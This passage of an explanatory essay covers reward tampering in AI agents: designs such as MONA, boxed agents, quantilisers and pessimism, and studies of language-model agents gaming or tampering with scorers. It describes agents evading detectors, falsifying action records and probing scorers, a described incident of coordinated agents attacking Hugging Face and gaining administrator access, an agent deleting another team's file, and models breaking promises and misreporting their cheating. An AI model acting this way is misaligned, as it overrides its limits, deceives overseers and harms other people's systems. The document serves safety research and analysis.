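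These results assume a very good supervisor. Uesato and colleagues got the approval ratings from a network they had trained on secure rewards, which designers facing real tampering would not have. Human supervisors would also have to judge actions the agent never took, without seeing what those actions would have led to.

The detector's failure shows that an agent can learn to evade a detector it trains against. The detector caught every episode with tampering when it was tested on an agent that had not trained against it. The agent that did train against it learned to move the two blocks a little at a time, and it tampered without setting off the detector in 46% of episodes.

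### Planning one step at a time

MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", also combines short-sighted training with far-sighted ratings, but the overseer rates the action that the agent actually takes. An ordinary agent chooses its action at step $i$ to maximise the first expression below, and a MONA agent maximises the second:

$$r(s_i,a_i) + \mathbb E\Big[\sum_{j>i} r(s_j,a_j)\Big] \qquad\qquad r^I(s_i,a_i) + r^A(s_i,a_i).$$

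Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A$ is the overseer's forecast of how much the action will help later. The overseer must make this forecast without seeing what the action leads to.

MONA targets *multi-step* reward hacking, where an early step is useful only because of a later one. For instance, an agent might block a camera now to exploit the lack of supervision later. Later rewards do not reinforce the early step, so training encourages that step only if the overseer approves of it.

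Farquhar and colleagues tested this form of sensor tampering in a gridworld called Camera Dropbox. The designers want the agent to push one box into a hole, and the episode ends when a camera detects a box going in. The agent can block the camera with a box and then score twice. It learned to do this when it planned many steps ahead, but not when it planned one step at a time. When the researchers added noise to the approval ratings, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task reliably. Even with a lot of noise, some horizons allowed the agent to complete the task but were too short for it to learn the hack.

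They repeated the comparison using a neural network and PPO, a widely used policy gradient algorithm. According to their released data, the agent hacked 91.5% of the time after ordinary training and did the task as intended only 7.7% of the time. The rates for MONA were 0% and 99.9%. In another run, MONA training started from a policy that always hacked, and the agent unlearned the hack. MONA can't have succeeded there just by keeping the agent from discovering the hack, so it must change which behaviour training reinforces.

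The other two environments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from Google. In one, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them, so it influenced its own evaluation. It got a reward for correct tests, whether or not they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, it learned to write the same trivial test ten times. For a list-sorting task, it tested an already sorted list and wrote a function that returned its input unchanged. With MONA, the model got less observed reward, but its code did better on tests it hadn't written.

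In the other environment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision using only the summary. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. The ordinary agent learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Its decisions scored higher than is possible without using nationality. MONA scored roughly as well as is possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality on an application did not affect its performance.

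The hack returned when the overseer's ratings depended on outcomes. The researchers gave each summary to a separate, fixed copy of the model and used the quality of that copy's decision as the approval rating, and the agent again learned to convey nationality through tone. The rating must therefore reflect whether a plan makes sense to the overseer in advance. Even a more accurate forecast can reward the hack, since participants in a prediction market might notice the hidden signal and correctly predict a high score.

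MONA's main drawback is that the agent won't learn good strategies that its overseer can't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. It looked like a mistake to top players at the time but turned out to be brilliant. An agent trained with MONA can still outperform its overseer. If the approval ratings correctly reflect how well an expert would do after each action, the agent does at least as well as the expert. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend the method for then-current systems, because developers could still detect and fix most reward hacking.

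A MONA agent could also carry out a multi-step hack by accident. The first step might earn high approval for some other reason, and the agent could then complete the hack. Farquhar and colleagues consider this much less dangerous than training that searches for such plans.

In the original Camera Dropbox experiments, the approval ratings came from a policy that already did the task perfectly. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced them with ratings from two trained classifiers, one predicting intended behaviour and one predicting hacking. The best version never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. This is weak evidence that learned approval is safe, because an agent that rarely completes the task has little chance to hack. The agent also trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and most results come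 from a single run. Longer training might lead to competent behaviour or to hacking.

### Boxed episodic agents

A physical barrier enforces the short horizon of Michael Cohen's boxed agent. The agent works in a sealed room with a human operator, and its time is divided into episodes. It values only the reward it will receive before the current episode ends, and opening the door ends the episode.

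Suppose the agent could persuade the operator to go out and build a machine that would control the agent's rewards. The operator would have to open the door first, which would end the episode before anyone built the machine. Power over the outside world therefore can't increase any reward that the agent values. This argument works only if the room prevents the agent from influencing the outside world and benefiting from that influence within the same episode.

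The agent must also have learned the right model of its rewards. A model in which this episode's reward depends on later events outside the room might fit all past rewards just as well. Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Marcus Hutter addressed this problem in 2020 by penalising models that need a lot of memory. They proved that the agent will probably eventually stop using models that include those outside events, if these need more memory than an accurate model that leaves the events out.

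The barrier does not prevent tampering inside the room. The agent still gains if it deceives the operator into entering a high reward before the episode ends.

### Choosing at random among good options

In the version proposed by Jessica Taylor, a *quantiliser* starts from a range of ordinary behaviour, such as what people would do, and chooses at random from the fraction $f$ with the highest expected reward, rather than choosing the single best option. No behaviour can become more than $1/f$ times as likely as it was originally. If people would tamper in one task out of 10,000, an agent that chooses from the top 1% will tamper in at most one task out of 100, however much reward tampering brings.

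Everitt and colleagues analyse a simpler version that visits every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least $\delta$, and stays there. They use the assumptions of Theorem 16, including that good states are common. If at most $q$ of $n$ states are corrupt, the best threshold is $\delta = 1-\sqrt{q/n}$, and the regret per step is at most

$$1 - \left(1-\sqrt{q/n}\right)^2.$$

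If one state in a thousand is corrupt, this bound on regret is about 0.06. The bound rises quickly as corruption becomes more common. Once more than about 9% of states are corrupt, it exceeds 0.5, while an agent can achieve an expected regret of at most 0.5 by picking a risky state at random.

They also tested quantilisers in their gridworld, which has one corrupt tile and one or more goal tiles worth 0.9. The table gives the average intended reward over 100 runs. Ordinary tiles are worth only 0.1, so under both thresholds the agent chooses among the goal tiles and the corrupt tile. The last column shows what the average would be if it chose evenly among them.

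| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Quantiliser, $\delta=0.2$ | Quantiliser, $\delta=0.8$ | Even choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.72 |

With two or four goal tiles, the results are close to what the theory predicts. The result of 0.05 is far below the prediction, and the paper doesn't explain why. Even when quantilisation works as predicted, some runs end up on the corrupt tile and stay there.

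Making an agent's actions more random is less effective than using this quantiliser. If 99 out of 100 actions lead to a corrupt state and one leads to a good state, a random action almost always leads to the corrupt one. The quantiliser chooses at random between the two states, so it picks the good one half the time.

### Assuming the worst

A *pessimistic* agent considers several models of the world and judges each plan by the worst result that any of them predicts. In the magic-box example, covering the display earns nothing if the distal model is true, while honest work earns 0.8 under either model. The pessimistic agent therefore keeps working, however many steps remain.

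Pessimism protects the display only while the agent considers the distal model plausible. If a piece of paper accidentally fell in front of the camera and the agent received a reward of 1, the agent might discard that model, and the protection would end. Pessimism can also stop an agent from doing anything useful, since almost any unfamiliar action has a bad outcome under some model.

Cohen and Hutter addressed this second problem in 2020 by having the agent hand over to a human mentor when its plans look too risky. They proved that, with high probability, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will never cause a kind of event that has not happened before unless the mentor causes it first. The agent eventually does at least about as well as the mentor, and asks for help less and less often. The proof assumes that the true model of the world is among those the agent considers, and its guarantee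 does not cover kinds of tampering that have already occurred.

### Deceived overseers and single-step tampering

MONA does not protect against tampering that an agent can complete in a single step. Farquhar and colleagues point out that an agent could copy the expected answers from its tests into its code without preparing for this in the previous step. They also prove that a MONA agent can have an incentive to influence the overseer's rating of its current action.

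| Design | Effect on the gain from tampering | If the agent can deceive the overseer | If one step is enough to tamper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled feedback | removes it, if few enough states are corrupt | fails if most reports about a state become false | works if the effect is confined to that state |
| Decoupled approval | removes it, if tampering changes all ratings equally | fails if the deception favours the action that causes it | works under the same condition |
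| MONA | removes the gain from preparing to tamper later | rewards any step that looks good to the overseer | no protection |
| Boxed episodic agent | removes the gain from power outside the room | agent can gain by deceiving the operator during the episode | no protection inside the room |
| Quantilisation | leaves it, but limits how often the agent tampers | limits deception in the same way | weak if easy ways to tamper are common |
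| Pessimism | leaves it, but the agent avoids the risk | works while the agent takes seriously a model in which deception earns nothing | works under the same condition |

Designers have some choice over how large a "step" is. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making steps no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately. But Uesato and colleagues expect people to find high-level actions, such as an instruction to another program, easier to rate than individual motor commands. A single high-level action could start a long sequence of tampering, which is one of their reasons for adding decoupling to short-sighted training.

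Decoupling protects a rating from the effects of the action the agent has just taken, but it can't correct an overseer who has misunderstood the proposed action. An overseer who wrongly expects a tampering action to turn out well will rate it highly before any tampering has taken place.

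## Do language-model agents tamper with their own scoring?

Most of the agents in the experiments so far learned to act in small simulated worlds. A language-model agent often works by running commands on an ordinary computer, where it may be able to access the program that scores its work. Some language models have rewritten their own reward functions in an experiment, and in July 2026 hundreds of agents looked for ways to deceive the scorer in an evaluation at OpenAI.

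A single act of tampering usually fits three different explanations. An agent that edits its scoring program may want a high reward. It may be so persistent at its assigned task that it will try anything that might produce a pass. Or it may be imitating text, since language models learn from writing that includes many examples of cheating and hacking. These explanations predict different behaviour in other situations. An agent that wants reward would tamper whenever it expected to gain, even on an easy task. A merely persistent agent would tamper only when stuck, and an imitating agent only when its situation resembled something it had read.

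### Training on tasks that models can game

Denison and colleagues ran the first direct test in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024). They trained language models on a *curriculum*, a series of tasks that offered more and more scope for gaming, then gave them unfamiliar tasks in which they could rewrite their own reward function. Some models did so without being trained to, in fewer than 1% of cases according to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. Neither retraining the models on better behaviour nor training them to be harmless eliminated the tampering.

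Rewriting the reward function is reward-function tampering in Everitt and colleagues' strict sense, so the experiment shows that a habit of gaming can extend to tampering. The likelihood argument also helps explain why retraining was not enough, if the retraining tasks offered no chance to edit the reward function.

The experiment provides much less evidence about what the models wanted. A model that consistently aimed for the highest reward would presumably edit its reward function whenever it saw that it could. A tampering rate below 1% looks more like the result of a habit of exploiting flaws that occasionally carries over to a new kind of flaw. But a model that wanted reward could tamper just as rarely if it seldom noticed the opportunity, or if it expected trouble for tampering.

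Low rates of tampering still matter when companies run many agents. If one agent in a thousand tampers, a company that runs 20,000 agents should expect about 20 cases. If agents can exchange messages, an agent that discovers a way to tamper can spread it to others that would not have discovered it themselves.

For the October 2026 review that reports these results, three reviewers assessed 19 studies of behaviour that could lead to people losing control of AI. They considered whether each experiment measured what it was meant to measure, whether it covered all of it, and whether its results would hold in real use. They gave Denison and colleagues' work the middle of three scores, "proceed with caution", on all three questions, and therefore judged that it makes reward hacking "weakly plausible". This label describes the strength of the evidence, not the probability of the behaviour.

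The reviewers' main reservation is that the curriculum was artificial. The experiment shows that training can produce a model that tampers, but not how readily ordinary training would do so. The reviewers also drew on a second study of reward hacking, in which reasoning models gamed their tasks. They trusted its measurements more, but it doesn't test tampering with a reward function.

### Gridworlds without a stated goal

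Çağatan and Zhao used no special training for the first part of their June 2026 study, which included the Boat Race run described earlier. They converted nine gridworlds from Leike and colleagues into text and gave them to four models. Each model played 100 games of up to 50 moves in each environment. The prompt showed the grid, the available moves and the model's last few steps, but did not mention a task or a reward.

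Only one of the nine, Tomato Watering, tests for tampering. It is the gridworld with a bucket that makes every tomato look watered, so using the bucket is input tampering. The table gives average rewards. The true reward counts only tomatoes the agent has really watered.

| Model | Observed reward | True reward | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 | 9.85 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 | 7.08 |
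| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 | 4.00 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 | 0 |

The differences suggest that three of the models used the bucket, but Çağatan and Zhao report average rewards rather than how often each model tampered. No model exploited the bucket fully. Çağatan and Zhao estimate the highest possible observed reward at about 55, roughly four times what GPT-5-mini got. Qwen3-235B-Instruct apparently never used the bucket, and it also did best at the real task.

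These results are weak evidence that the models had reward as a goal, because the prompt never told them there was a reward. A model might walk to the bucket just because it looks important on the map. Similarly, in another gridworld, Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a high safety score for not avoiding an off switch, but its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the switch for an item to collect. When the game shut it down, it concluded that it had picked up the item.

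In the Absent Supervisor gridworld, a shortcut carries a penalty only when a supervisor is present. A well-informed reward-seeker would take the shortcut only when the supervisor was absent, but all four models preferred it in both cases, which is also evidence against reading them as reward-seekers.

Some failures happened because the model didn't know the task. When Çağatan and Zhao told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps in Boat Race, its true reward rose from $-9.06$ to 21.96. Qwen3-235B-Thinking had scored 48.42 without that instruction, so the missing instruction was not the only problem.

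In the second part of the study, Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller Qwen models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on observed reward in four of the gridworlds. Before training, these models scored badly on both observed and true reward. After training in Boat Race, the two largest got an observed reward of about 22 and a true reward near 0, because they stepped back and forth on one arrow tile. In Absent Supervisor, the largest model reached about 40 in observed reward and 25 in true reward. Training on a flawed reward therefore produced gaming that the models had shown little sign of before. Çağatan and Zhao left Tomato Watering out of these runs, so they did not test whether such training also leads to tampering.

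### The July 2026 incident at OpenAI

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026, after the studies the review assessed, weakens the review's reservation about artificial conditions. OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could break into software, and nobody was trying to make the agents tamper. Each task specifies a weakness in a program, and the agent has to use it to obtain a *flag*, a piece of data that proves the break-in succeeded.

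The two main accounts, published on the same day in August, are OpenAI's own *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR's team, which included a researcher from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. This was too much for the team to read, so it relied heavily on AI agents for the analysis, and it warns that such agents are often unreliable.

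OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and set up a shared message board. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A model that OpenAI used only for internal research was responsible for most of this. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) attributes roughly 5% of the activity to another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

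Within four hours, according to Greenblatt, the agents had found a general way to work out the flags without using the specified weaknesses. Submitting a flag obtained this way would have been gaming, because the scorer would have run as written and credited a break-in that never happened. OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag, so this would have been enough for a perfect score.

But the agents had read the published paper on ExploitGym. They inferred that the scorer would also check the record of their actions and reject any flag they had not obtained in the intended way, so they spent days trying to deceive a check that OpenAI had not installed. The table classifies their efforts using Everitt and colleagues' terms, with the score as the observed reward.

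| What the agents tried | Classification | Result by July 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Work out the flag without the break-in | gaming | worked, but the agents thought it would not count |
| Replace the program with one that was easier to break into | attempted input tampering | they built easier versions, but METR never saw a replacement succeed |
| Falsify the record of their actions | attempted input tampering | they falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts, in small tests |
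| Interfere with the scoring process | attempted reward-function tampering | they learned a little about how the scorer ran, but found no general method |

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. Many agents aimed to find records of other ExploitGym runs there that would show how the scorer worked. Breaking into another company's computers was the most harmful part of the incident, but it was preparation for tampering because it did not itself change any score.

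The false records could not have raised a score either, because OpenAI's scorer never read them. They could still have misled people, since METR used the same transcripts as evidence. All the falsification METR found was obvious, but it cannot rule out having missed something subtler.

METR's investigation covered events up to July 13. OpenAI reports that over the next six days, agents turned back to its internal network and gained full administrator access to a group of research computers. These computers supported the virtual machines that run agents' commands. Designers who assumed that agents could not reach the scoring process would have drawn the wrong causal diagram.

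### Experiments on the scorer

Some of the agents' experiments resemble holding paper in front of the magic box's display. An ExploitGym agent stops running once it submits its answer, so it cannot observe how the scorer treats that answer. The agents on the message board worked around this limit by arranging for information about the scorer to reach the others after one of them had submitted. One such experiment revealed the beginning of the command that started the scorer.

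One agent planned an ambitious version of an experiment that could have gone wrong and ruined its own result. It then weighed the risk against the benefit, much as in the 400-step example. It estimated that the experiment would help in fewer than 5% of cases and might do damage in more than 20%, so it abandoned the plan minutes before submitting.

In the 400-step example, an agent with little time left should not test, because it cannot use what it learns. This changes when agents pool information. The agents recruited volunteers that were near the end of their runs or believed they had already lost their chance of a pass. These volunteers gave up little by testing, and hundreds of other agents could use the answer. Short horizons are therefore a weaker safeguard if agents can share what they learn and care whether other agents succeed.

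### What were the agents trying to achieve?

METR had an AI agent classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of other runs, and 21 in helping other agents. An agent could have several motives, but the main motive was understanding the scorer for about 60% and finding solutions or records for about 30%. METR did not check these classifications in detail.

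OpenAI puts more weight on the search for answers, which it calls "a primary driver" of the incident. But it also reports that many agents kept attacking Hugging Face for days after they had the correct flag, because they were thinking about how the scorer might judge them. OpenAI calls this reasoning *metagaming* and found that it did not improve scores.

The faked break-ins are the best evidence that many agents wanted to pass. A fake is useful only if it convinces a scorer, so an agent that cared only about doing the task as set would have no reason to make one. METR found little sign that agents wanted to deceive people, although the agents often reasoned about getting past automatic checks.

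Another detail suggests that training had shaped the agents' ideas about scorers. They tried to falsify the record of their actions but did not try to falsify their written reasoning, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read both. OpenAI tries not to train on its models' written reasoning, and METR suggests that the agents may have learned from this that scorers ignore it. If so, they applied what they had learned in training to an evaluation, where the score was meant to measure them.

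There is also good evidence that the agents were persistent. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Some were impossible, and many agents had worked this out. Agents that tamper only when stuck would be expected to show this pattern, but agents that want reward could show it too, because an agent that wants a high score has no need to cheat on a task it can do honestly.

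Neither a desire for reward nor persistence fully explains how the agents treated one another. Of the 533 agents METR examined that were on the message board before the attack, more than 90% soon joined the attack. Many took on jobs from other agents without asking whether their own task would benefit. One reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another agreed to end its run for an experiment when others urged it to, even though it had plenty of its budget left. It reasoned that its own prospects might already be close to zero.

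An agent that cared only about its own score would have no reason to make such a sacrifice, even if it had nothing to lose. The agents may have cared about the group's success, or they may have been copying the behaviour around them. OpenAI lists the adoption of other agents' goals as a separate cause of the incident. The group's influence was strong, but a few agents refused to take part because they considered the attack unethical.

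The evidence here is better than in the gridworlds because investigators could read the agents' reasoning. It suggests that a large share of agents were concerned with the scorer, though this concern was mixed with persistence and deference to the group. It does not establish that any agent valued a high score for its own sake. An agent might seek a pass because it believes it was instructed to.

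The setting also made a large difference. OpenAI later built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate of compromises could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses for ChatGPT. The instructions might have changed what the model was trying to do or made it expect closer supervision, and we can't tell which from the lower rate.

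### What these agents had learned in training

The likelihood argument started from a training record without tampering. OpenAI's investigation suggests that the training record of its internal research model did not fully meet that condition. In one of the training runs that contributed to the model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files or evaluation code and inspected system settings, and training reinforced this behaviour.

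OpenAI found a case in which an agent was asked to recreate a software package. The agent exploited an unknown weakness in its testing interface to reach the original package, copied it into its answer and received a high reward. Its written reasoning had included the question of whether this was allowed. Copying the answer is closer to gaming than to tampering, because the agent did not change how the reward was computed. However, the agent also broke through a barrier in the testing system, and the reward reinforced that step along with the copying.

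Byrnes's argument about undetected rule-breaking applies directly to a record like this. OpenAI says only that this reinforcement may have contributed to the model's behaviour in July.

### How often do agents cheat?

Most known cheating by language-model agents is gaming. OpenAI describes most reward hacks as simple shortcuts, such as finding the answer on a public website or in the saved history of a project's code.

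In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which records how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and 25 scenarios. Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026) reports that the scenarios use 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. The table combines figures from these two sources with figures from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

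| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

These figures cover more than tampering with the scorer. Faisal's description of cheating also includes reaching a goal in a way that undermines it and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. The agent did not tamper with its scoring, and careless persistence explains its behaviour at least as well as a wish for a high score.

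A low rate of gaming therefore doesn't show that an agent would leave its scoring process alone if it had the chance to alter it. The agent's goal might favour tampering but still rule out the shortcuts that these scenarios offer. A high rate doesn't prove that the goal favours tampering either, though Denison and colleagues' results suggest that training a model to game its tasks can lead it to tamper.

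Stricter scoring can reduce gaming, but it also increases the incentive to tamper for an agent whose goal is to pass. The ExploitGym agents believed they faced a strict scorer and responded by trying to falsify its inputs. Stricter scoring is still worthwhile, but designers must also protect the scorer and its inputs.

Cheating is also common in tests of hacking skill by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body. AISI defines cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal that the rules forbid or that lies outside the task. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, AISI ran each model 475 times, and GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%. With so few runs, differences of a point or two could easily be due to chance.

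The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* lists the common methods of cheating. Agents searched online for solutions, probed the evaluation software to extract answers, and attacked computers outside the exercise, sometimes including the one that hosted the model. Probing comes closest to tampering, but reading an answer from the software does not change the scoring. AISI concludes that the details of a model's training substantially affect how it cheats, so greater capability alone does not explain the behaviour.

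### Asking the agents afterwards

When an agent's behaviour fits several motives, we can ask the agent about it, but its answers may be unreliable. AISI asked models whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious. The models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Even models that acknowledged what they had done often described it as allowed.

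AISI thinks some of these answers may reflect genuine misunderstanding. An agent that misread the rules may have been doing the task as it understood it, in which case its cheating is poor evidence that it cared more about its score than about the task. But a model that had learned to give reassuring answers could say the same thing, so the denials don't show whether the agent misunderstood.

Misunderstanding explains less of what happened at OpenAI. In the sample of transcripts METR checked for this, agents often wrote while acting that their behaviour did not fit the intent of the task. METR found no agent that had concluded attacking Hugging Face was part of the task.

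## Which goal does training produce when the rewards fit several?

The July 2026 incident did not show whether any of the agents wanted a high score for its own sake. Researchers disagree about whether training on rewards tends to make agents want this. Alex Turner argued in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, that it probably doesn't, and that people who worry about tampering often assume without argument that it does.

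### Turner's objection

Turner notes that after an agent acts, the training algorithm uses the reward to adjust the agent's network, so that the computations behind a well-rewarded action are more likely to run again in similar situations. The reward need not appear in the agent's thinking. Similarly, someone who breeds only the dogs with the shortest legs does not produce dogs that want short legs.

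His example is a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts trash in a bin. At that moment the robot's network is processing information about trash, bins and movements, so pressing the button strengthens those computations. If the robot later learns what the button does and considers seizing it, it judges that plan by the dispositions it already has. Those concern trash, and pressing the button puts no trash in the bin. Training has not reinforced thoughts about tampering in an agent that has never tampered, so the agent has no particular reason to start.

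If Turner is right, the likelihood argument still holds but would matter less. This is because training would build the agent's dispositions from what it did, and nothing it did involved the button.

Turner limits the argument to methods that adjust a policy directly, including the policy gradient algorithms commonly used to train language models. The argument doesn't apply to the reward maximisers that Everitt and colleagues analyse, which choose plans by the reward they predict.

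Human behaviour offers some support. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes notes that many people avoid a highly addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. Taking the drug would be rewarding, but it conflicts with their learned values, and they act on those values. Some people even change the reward. An alcoholic may take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, and an opioid addict may take naltrexone, which blocks the effects of opioids.

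The disulfiram example is less reassuring for designers, because someone who takes the drug interferes with their own reward process to protect what they already value, without wanting more reward. A trained agent could do the same, much as the TI-considering agent walks around the user to keep its present reward function. Even if Turner is right that agents won't tamper to get reward, they may still tamper to avoid being changed.

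### Replies to Turner

Cohen told the podcast Hear This Idea that a reinforcement-learning agent learns how its actions lead to future rewards and then selects actions to maximise those rewards. Such an agent is designed to pursue reward. It is an open question whether ordinary training could make a network without this design behave the same way.

Cohen's example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games suggests how this could happen. If training favours agents that do well in new games, it favours agents that can work out what earns reward in those games and pursue it.

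Training could also strengthen a way of choosing actions along with the actions themselves. Suppose Turner's robot sometimes looks for the nearest trash and sometimes predicts what would look tidiest to its trainer. If the trainer can see only half the room, the second method earns more reward per hour. Training will then reinforce that method, provided the algorithm can connect the reward with the computation that led to it.

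This reply requires the robot to think about its trainer's judgement at least occasionally. A simple trash robot probably never does, but a language model may well, because it is trained on text about graders, reward and cheating before reinforcement learning begins. Turner's premise that training never reinforced such thoughts could therefore be true of one system and false of another.

Byrnes describes a possibility in between, in which training gradually shapes an agent's desires to fit the reward function more closely. If training continues long enough, the desires also fit the function's mistakes, and the agent exploits those mistakes. If training stops early, the desires depend on what happened to occur in training. An agent could therefore resemble Turner's robot early in a run and a reward maximiser later.

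The two accounts predict different behaviour when a grader and a user disagree.

| Situation | If training strengthened habits aimed at the task | If training produced an aim at reward |
|---|---|---|
| Agent comes to believe its grader rewards something the user doesn't want | keeps doing the task | does what the grader rewards |
| Agent finds a safe way to tamper | ignores it, unless tampering serves some other goal | uses it |
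| Training continues with the same rewards | habits grow stronger | behaviour follows the grader more closely |

### Teaching a model what its grader wants

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, 2026) tested what happens when the grader and the user disagree. It defines *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what its grader rewards.

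Stating the grader's preference in the prompt may not reveal which goal a model has learned, because the model may not believe the statement, or it may recognise the test and do what it thinks the tester wants. In one trial, a model decided to side with users because it expected graders to reward that.

They therefore changed what the models believed by training them further on invented documents, a technique called *synthetic document finetuning*. In one document, a video script, graders favour Python code that builds lists with compact expressions called comprehensions rather than with loops. In another, the transcript of a company meeting, OpenAI's leadership is committed to double quotation marks. They used about 4,600 documents for each belief. The documents described what people or graders preferred but never how AI models behaved, so the models couldn't just imitate behaviour they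 had read about.

Changing one belief at a time gave misleading results. The researchers had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership. When it learned from the documents that European law required comprehensions, it inferred that the leadership would want to comply and started writing comprehensions. Similarly, a model that learned of a grader's preference might infer that users shared it.

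To prevent this, they taught each model two opposing preferences. In one copy, the grader wanted comprehensions and users wanted loops. In the other copy, the preferences were reversed. If $f$ stands for using comprehensions, the measure is

$$\text{gap} = P(f \mid \text{grader wants } f, \text{ users don't}) - P(f \mid \text{users want } f, \text{ grader doesn't}).$$

The gap is 1 for a model that always follows the grader, $-1$ for one that always follows users, and 0 for one that ignores both. The researchers used log-odds instead of percentages when averaging over different tasks, so a change from 90% to 99% counts as much as one from 50% to about 92%.

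The researchers first tried the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with about 120 billion parameters. They had trained one to please users, one to please graders and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right target for all three. On three other sets of tasks, it wrongly indicated that the user-pleasing model slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that model, since the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader.

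### What changed during o3's training

The main experiment used four *checkpoints*, or saved versions, from early to late in a reinforcement-learning run for OpenAI's o3 model. The run trained for capability, with no safety training, so its checkpoints are not the o3 that OpenAI released. Højmark and colleagues tested three choices of coding style with every pairing of four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. They tested each combination with the preferences both ways round, which made 36 finetuned copies of each checkpoint. They gave these copies 14 sets of coding tasks.

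The average gap in the grader's favour grew from the early to the late checkpoints in every comparison that included the grader, while the gaps between other authorities changed comparatively little. If later checkpoints had simply become better at absorbing the documents, we would expect those other gaps to have grown too. The increase was clear on short Python tasks but uncertain on some of the more complex ones.

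The choice between single and double quotation marks is harmless, so the researchers also set honesty against completing a task. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task no matter what, while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other learned that the grader rewarded honesty, while the leadership wanted the task finished. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor never to use a certain editing tool, although it needed the tool to complete its coding task.

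| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In one run, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the tests would fail if it kept its word. It promised not to use the tool, then used it. The pattern was similar in a second test, where the model could falsify regulatory reports.

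The late checkpoint broke promises at close to the 87% rate before it read the documents, so they did not teach it to do so. The belief that the grader wanted honesty lowered the rate to 9%. Because the apparent good behaviour depended on this belief about grading, a developer who saw only the 9% result would have been wrongly reassured.

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks. Both had learned to edit the files containing the unit tests, which is reward-function tampering in Everitt and colleagues' sense. On short Python tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 for the version that edited tests. For Kimi K2.5, a larger open-weight model from Moonshot, it rose from 2 points to 15. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the training seems to have taught the models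 more than how to edit tests.

### How far the result settles the dispute

The late checkpoint behaved as the reward-seeking account predicts. This is also compatible with Turner's description of how reward works, because training could have reinforced the model's thoughts about graders as it reinforces anything else that leads to reward. The result is mainly evidence against the expectation that such thoughts will be too rare or too useless for training to strengthen.

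The results of Højmark and colleagues do not establish that the late o3 checkpoint valued reward for its own sake. A model might try to please its grader in order to protect some other goal from further training, and they do not try to separate these motives. They also did not give the o3 checkpoints a way to alter the grader. A model that does whatever its grader rewards might leave the grader alone, just as a student who writes what the examiner likes might never think of changing the marks.

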